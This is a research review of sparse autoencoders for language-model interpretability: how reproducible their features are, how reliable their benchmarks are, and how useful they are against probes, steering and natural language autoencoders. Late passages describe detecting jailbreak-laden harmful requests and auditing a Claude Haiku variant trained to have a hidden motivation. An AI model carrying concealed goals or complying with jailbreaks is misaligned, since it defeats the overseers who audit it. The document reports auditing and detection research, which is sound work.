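The latents of Matryoshka SAEs still vary between training runs, despite the nesting (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). To measure how much ordinary SAEs vary, Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

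Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents were shared between seeds. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher with a single SAE would therefore have an incomplete list of features without knowing it, and could not tell from a good description of a latent whether another SAE would learn it too. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

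In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to study what the unshared latents do. They counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52 percent were stable, with a match in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 percent. These numbers look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test compares only decoder directions, which makes it easier to pass.

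They then switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did far more damage. The unstable latents mostly respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words.

The unstable latents of different runs also occupy much the same part of activation space. If several features lie in one plane, two SAEs may both find the plane but describe it with axes rotated relative to each other, so none of the axes match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. The shared region's effective dimension is roughly 60 percent of the whole space's, so finding it again is less impressive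 than finding the same plane again.

This is a good defence of the SAE as a whole, but it supports the individual latents less strongly. If the choice of axes depends on the seed, there is no particular reason to think a latent in that region is one of the model's features, however well its description fits. The small average effect is reassuring when studying what drives GPT-2 on ordinary text, but less so when looking for a rare behaviour.

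The random seed affects some SAE designs more than others. When both explained 90.2 percent of the variance, a TopK SAE had 11.8 percent unstable latents and a JumpReLU SAE had 3.8 percent. Longer training helped at first, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they pooled the latents of several runs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a normal one, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

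Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest shares of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An average auto-interpretability score does not reflect this because it counts every latent equally. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supply over 30 percent.

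### A theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the most developed case that there is a true list of features for SAEs to find. It assumes every activation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a fixed list, and that the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It then proves that any shorter list that describes the same activations exactly must use at least twice as many items on some inputs, and in that sense the true list is the only efficient one.

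Their main result, the recovery principle, is that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms recovers the most common ones if it has the right sparsity, and that larger SAEs keep those and add rarer ones. The intuition is similar to choosing a vocabulary. A person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but would then need a clumsy correction to describe a tree on its own. Over many descriptions, having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" is more efficient.

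The proof guarantees that an SAE recovers an atom if that atom is more common, by some constant factor, than all the atoms that do not fit in the SAE combined. If the frequency of atoms is inversely proportional to the square of their rank, an SAE must be four times as large to guarantee recovery of twice as many atoms. The guaranteed share of latents therefore shrinks as the SAE grows, which is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs trained with different seeds share a smaller proportion of their latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees.

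Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

- Latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different data should have latents in common. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main directions in data.
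- Large SAEs should recover both parents and children. In hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

The third prediction implies that a general latent lost to splitting should eventually come back, and they found cases where it did. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent activated on at least 88 percent of the examples in each of four groups of words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the closest match activated on only 24 to 39 percent in three of the groups. With 131,072, a single latent again activated on at least 93 percent in all four. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so they suspect splitting mostly results from allowing too few active latents.

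This seems to conflict with the finding that absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but the theory's assumptions explain much of the difference. In the theory, an SAE can use up to K latents and gains nothing by using fewer, whereas an L1 penalty always favors lower total activation. Peng and colleagues also assume that a child feature can fire more strongly than its parent. Full absorption would then require the parent latent to be negative, which is impossible, because it subtracts the child's strength from the parent latent. Nobody knows K for a real model, so nobody can be sure they have set the sparsity correctly.

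The matches are evidence that many latents are reproducible, as they would be if SAEs recovered a true list of atoms. They are weaker evidence that those latents are the model's own features, because SAEs trained with the same loss can make the same mistakes. Both models in these tests were embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. The evidence on absorption and seeds comes instead from the inner layers of models that generate text, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

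## What the unexplained error and tests on random networks show

An SAE's reconstruction never quite equals the activation, and researchers call the missing part dark matter. If dark matter consists only of features the SAE was too small to learn, wider SAEs should gradually remove it.

### The error that remains as SAEs grow

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their reconstruction error. For an SAE with n latents, k of them active at once, the formula has this form:

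error = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but B(k) does not depend on width. The formula fitted the data much better with this constant than without it. According to the fitted values, about 20 percent of the variance would remain unexplained with 32 active latents, and 18 percent with 128, however wide the SAE became. Gao and colleagues had seen no obvious reason for such a floor. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which is very hard for an SAE to model.

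The formula cannot hold at every width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent, which would make the reconstruction perfect but the latents useless. The constant describes a trend among SAEs that people can train.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct also affects the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much compute. The same SAE still scores 98.2 percent on a common metric that compares this increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations altogether.

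### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether an activation predicts what an SAE will miss, using 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they subtracted the reconstruction from the activation x to get an error vector e. A linear probe on x predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the squared length of e. A linear map from x to e itself predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in e on activations not used to fit the map.

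Missing features would produce this kind of error. Suppose an SAE has no latent for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others. The SAE omits that component of x, and a matrix that picks out the same component predicts the omission exactly. Engels and colleagues call bx the linear error and the remainder, e − bx, the nonlinear error. They also checked whether the matrix was only correcting reconstructions that were too short. If it were, bx would point almost exactly along x, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

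Wider SAEs had less linear error. In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, though it fell when more latents could be active. In the other layers tested, it seemed to fall somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens.

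Several follow-up tests suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error. A linear probe can predict a vector's squared length well if the vector is a sum of sparse features at nearly right angles. The prediction is almost perfect for whole activations, and notably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error from a single SAE, chosen because it had about the same amount of each. The new SAEs left 59 percent of the nonlinear error and 54 percent of the linear error unexplained, and the latents for nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are fairly small, so they are weak evidence that the two errors differ in kind. Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to the error's size,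 so nonlinear error is not harmless noise.

One possible cause is that the encoder picks the wrong latents. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and used gradient pursuit, a slower search, to choose the same number of latents for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a similar search reduced total error by 15 to 25 percent, but its dictionaries had only 4,096 latents. Engels and colleagues also found that SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error.

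Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces, such as slightly wrong directions or strengths. Linear error would then be a mixture of missing features and a dense part of the activation that no sparse dictionary can capture. To check whether their method could separate these sources, they treated an SAE's own reconstructions as activations and added known amounts of noise. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the SAE's mistakes. The method did not work on sums of random directions, though, so the explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, the constant nonlinear error is a fault of SAEs and is little evidence about whether models have nonlinear features.

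Later work supports the link between linear error and missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The clinical SAEs had apparently learned some of the linear structure that the general-purpose ones missed.

The shape of the activations may explain some of the remaining error. A few decoder directions can only span a flat region, so they can't exactly fit activations that lie on a curved surface. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, examined 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Extra width helped less in layers where the activations were more curved, and measures of shape predicted this better than a layer's depth did. Only six layers had enough SAE sizes to estimate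 a floor, the level at which error appears to stop falling as width grows. Within each model, the floor was higher in layers with more curved, higher-dimensional activations. In artificial data that varied curvature and dimension separately, curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, and SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat data almost without error. Six layers are limited evidence for a floor in real models, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether it would persist at unlimited width.

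Curved features could also use up latents that an SAE needs for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case real features resemble.

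### SAEs trained on random networks

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show that the latents reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training TopK SAEs on both trained and random networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The random networks came in three versions:

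- one with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model)
- the original model before any training

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so its input did not identify the token.

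They then compared auto-interpretability scores. In their version of the test, the language model saw texts with certain tokens marked and used its description of a latent to judge whether those tokens activated that latent. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the model always ranks correct markings above incorrect ones.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The trained network had a larger advantage in small models, which fits the clear difference earlier work found in one-layer models. The result may not extend beyond language, since Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

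These scores may be accurate. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, and a random network still carries information about which word it received. To find out how many latents were this simple, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, the latents remained tied to one or a few tokens, a difference from trained models that the auto-interpretability score does not capture.

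Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have interpretable latents. One is that language is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible words and ideas. If an input is x = Dz, where D holds the feature directions and z holds their activations, which are mostly zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. The other reason is that random networks may create sparse structure themselves. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had sparse features. They do not say which explanation matters more.

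An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title better fits the paper's conclusion that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find such computations in trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values. Another fixes the encoder directions at random values, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at least 0.8.

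The best baselines came close to a fully trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They scored 0.87 for interpretability (0.90 for the trained SAE), 0.69 for detecting a concept with a single latent (0.72), and 0.73 for causal editing (0.72). In the editing test, researchers might change latents so that the model's answer for the country Paris is in becomes Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

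No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder, which scored about 0.55 on editing. Probing uses only the latent values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. With a frozen encoder, the probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

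Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can also move well away from their random starting directions. If a latent starts in direction w, it can move to 0.8w + 0.6f, where f is any direction at right angles to w. Its cosine similarity with f is then 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter minimum similarity with w of 0.95, which still allows a similarity with f of about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

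The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the criticism of the metrics still holds, because partly random SAEs should do much worse if these scores measured how well SAEs recover features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Most of the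 recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a simple proof that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right directions. If all activations lie along a single direction v, an SAE can reconstruct them perfectly using two latents that point at equal angles to either side of v. When both fire equally, their components perpendicular to v cancel, although neither latent points along v. This works for many different angles, so infinitely many SAEs fit the data equally well.

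Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data may be harder than real activations. The data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the main Gemma SAEs use 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. The theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) guarantees full recovery only when features are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Still, TopK's near-perfect result on the version with equally common features shows that this version was solvable, so the difficulty of the data does not explain why the other SAE designs failed on it.

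On real activations, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again came close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage came from the artificial data, but that does not follow from their own argument. If the standard metrics cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features, they cannot show that TopK has failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

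### Which benchmarks hold up

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. He ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE to measure noise. Where possible, he also compared the scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. He then checked whether scores improved during training and could distinguish between similar SAEs.

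Two of the evaluations did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to gender. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE trained. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, also scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both evaluations.

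| Evaluation | Variation between repeat runs | Correlation with true feature match | Distinguishes similar SAEs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.2% | No separate test | Yes, with 1 or 5 latents |
| Probing, 5 datasets | 1.2% with 1 latent, 0.3% with 5 | 0.48 to 0.87 | No |
| Causal editing (RAVEL), overall score | 0.2% | Not testable on artificial data | Yes |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.5% | Not testable on artificial data | No |
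| SCR | 4.4% with 10 latents, 6.2% with 500 | 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.64 with 500 | No |
| TPP | 23% with 50 latents, 2.8% with 500 | −0.03 with 10 latents, 0.60 with 500 | No |

Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test. The overall editing score was also reliable, but nobody has checked it against known features. The smaller probing test tracks true quality reasonably well, but it is so easy that it doesn't separate good SAEs from each other. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Auto-interpretability gives consistent results, but it could not distinguish similar SAEs.

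Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined reliably distinguished four variants of a Matryoshka SAE. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which can be good even when an SAE has found few of the true features.

The audit also makes the frozen-SAE results harder to interpret. Chanin estimates that in the smaller probing test with one latent, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used this kind of test, and their trained SAE beat the best baseline by about 0.03. The difference was not statistically significant, even though they averaged three runs. The baseline may have seemed to match the trained SAE partly because the test was too noisy to distinguish them. The 113-dataset version can detect a difference of 0.004 with one latent, so it would give a much clearer answer.

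## Are SAEs useful where simpler methods exist?

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, and SAEs with random parts can score well on the usual metrics, so some researchers judge SAEs by what people can do with them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this approach in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs are eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. The task should be one that people outside interpretability care about, and SAEs should be compared with well-built alternatives. Even if an SAE didn't beat the best alternative, coming close with a different approach would be a good sign.

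Smith and colleagues admit that results on a single task are weak evidence for or against SAEs. SAEs may fail only because the task suits them badly, or succeed because the chosen task favours them.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful user requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They cared most about out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which use data of a different kind from the training data, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training examples, such as formatting. A k-sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents, so it is less able to do this. If those latents represent concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should still work when the formatting changes.

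They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Most of these set up a role play. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained. The OOD examples came from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

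Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the OOD examples. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the OOD examples, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

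The SAEs' training data explains part of their gap to the linear probe. DeepMind had trained the original SAEs, from Gemma Scope, on ordinary text rather than on the model's own conversations. Finetuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better.

Information lost in the SAE's reconstructions explains another part. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the activations, it scored only 0.002 lower on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 lower on the OOD ones. With the finetuned SAE, the OOD drop was still 0.039. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct evidently held information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on the OOD prompts.

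The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, though. The linear probe was so close to perfect that no SAE could have beaten it. The probe also benefited from the SAEs, which the team had used to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. It may also be a fuzzy idea that depends on who labels the data, but then it is odd that the linear probe generalised so well. Or the concept may be simple enough, but the SAE may have learned it badly, perhaps because of absorption, or may lack some of the directions it needs, which better SAEs could fix. Finally, an accidental pattern may have a latent just as clean as the one for violence, so using few latents would not favour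 the right ones. They suspect a mixture of these, and they are no longer confident that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data.

The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment" but keep SAEs as one of its tools. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs are not useless and that some people should keep working on them, but that they were unlikely to transform interpretability and the field had probably over-invested in them. The harmful-intent result would not have been enough by itself, but there were also other negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team still wanted to see work on the known faults of SAEs, and named Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

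### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, for which they collected 113 datasets. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

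Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's options leads to a better probe. They first chose among five standard methods, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), based on performance on validation data. They then added SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents to the options, chose again the same way, and checked whether the chosen probe scored better on unseen test data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score, which may be best only by luck.

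With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs when data was plentiful, so they made the problem harder in four ways:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced data, with between 5 and 95 percent positive examples
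- wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- changed data, with eight OOD test sets that used, for example, another language or altered names

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, even though at some settings the researcher would have picked them for as many as 40 datasets. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the data has changed, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. Logistic regression did better on average.

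One of the failures shows why a readable latent may not generalise. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's description was accurate but did not indicate that it was specific to English.

Several apparent successes for SAEs also shrank once Kantamneni and colleagues built better alternatives. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in a prompt instead of its value on the last token. Across 60 of the datasets, this change raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the competing linear probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a simple probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE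 probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

In CoLA, a grammar dataset, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences suggested that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression flagged the same sort of mislabelled sentences, so finding them did not require an SAE. But on the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent still agreed with the language models considerably more often than logistic regression did. A plausible reason is that a probe on one latent has so few parameters that it can hardly learn the labellers' mistakes.

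Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The eight designs included Matryoshka SAEs, which fix most absorption, so that does not seem to be enough to make SAEs good probes.

The study is strong evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose classifiers. It's weaker evidence about whether latents match features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

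### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs to change what it writes. With an SAE, a researcher finds a latent for the desired concept and raises its value. The simplest alternative is difference-in-means, where the researcher averages the activations on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

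In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that steering worked much better without an SAE on CLaS-Bench, a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of correct language and relevance when applied to the residual stream, but 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two results come from different layers, 20 and 25, and the methods did not have the same layers to choose from. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore conclude that the residual-stream procedure as a whole was better, but do not attribute the entire gap to the SAE.

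Prompting is simpler still, and in a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues covering 500 concepts, asking the model to include a concept worked better than raising the matching latent. Finetuning also worked better. Part of the problem may be that researchers usually pick the latent that best detects a concept, which may have little effect on the output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Better selection could narrow the gap, but the need for careful selection also makes the method somewhat less appealing compared with a one-line prompt.

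### Discovering unknown concepts

All of these tasks begin with a concept that somebody has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an ICML 2026 paper, that this is why SAEs do badly on them. Three of the paper's five authors also developed the theory of atomic features. Anyone who knows which concept they want can label examples or write a prompt. An SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about the concept than the original activation does, so an SAE probe starts at a disadvantage. Unlike a linear probe, though, an SAE can list concepts that nobody has thought of.

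Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, from work led by Movva. A researcher might have thousands of news headlines and want to know what makes people click on them. The method trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. If a description is "mentions protest", the hypothesis is that headlines mentioning protest get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Smith and colleagues had asked for a case like this, where SAEs beat reasonable alternatives on a measurable task.

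The second example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work, which used a close relative of the SAE to study how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", and before the model had written any of the second line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions on the latents confirmed it. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

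Peng and colleagues also explain why the faults of SAEs matter less here. Once a latent has suggested a concept, a researcher can label the data for it and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests can still lead to a correct conclusion about protests, whereas in a classifier each miss is an error. This seems right to me for false leads, but it does not help when a concept has no latent or its latent has a misleading description, because then there is nothing to check. An incomplete list of hypotheses matters less to a sociologist than to someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour.

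In an early version of DeepMind's harmful-intent study, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be a latent for question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. Smith and colleagues had not been looking for question marks, and they were not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes unless they had also read through the data.

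Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where a latent that fires mainly on punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so the simpler method would have exposed the flaw too.

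The simpler method, a linear probe, was an afterthought in this case. It also gives only one direction, in which the most important pattern may hide the second and third. An SAE separates these patterns into different latents, and sites such as Neuronpedia already describe many of them. SAEs are therefore faster and more convenient for debugging datasets, but no one has shown that they find flaws that other methods cannot.

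Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results, and they don't treat it as a strict rule. They cite newer work in which SAEs do well with known concepts, including unlearning in image generators. They also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case being good at discovery would not justify much more SAE research. Detecting harmful requests is one such problem. SAEs also now have a direct competitor for one discovery task, finding out why a model behaves strangely.

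### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic introduced this competitor in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into ordinary text instead of a list of latents. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, the method starts with two extra copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written explanation. The other learns to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. (Kantamneni also led the 113-dataset study.)

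Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that closely fits Peng and colleagues' idea of discovery. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor had to work out the motivation. In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had let auditors succeed by leading them to the training data that caused the behaviour, but this auditor had no access to that data. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools, including SAEs.

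This is a single artificial case, and an auditor that fails at least 85 percent of the time is not yet reliable. Still, it is a poor result for SAEs on the sort of task that is supposed to suit them best, and it suggests that their success at discovery may be partly due to a lack of competing methods.

NLAs also share a basic weakness with SAEs, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations. Anthropic found that NLAs sometimes invent details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Readers can check a claim like that against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take more computation than SAEs because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. An SAE needs only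 a small calculation for each one, so it remains more practical for scanning long transcripts.

### Where the laboratories stand

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and six colleagues, December 2025) describes the DeepMind team's change of direction more fully. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on concrete tasks. They regret spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which taught them little about what SAEs could do. They now regard SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but think that someone with a clear target is better off building a dataset for it. They and Peng and colleagues largely agree on the facts, and differ mainly on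 how much more research SAEs deserve.

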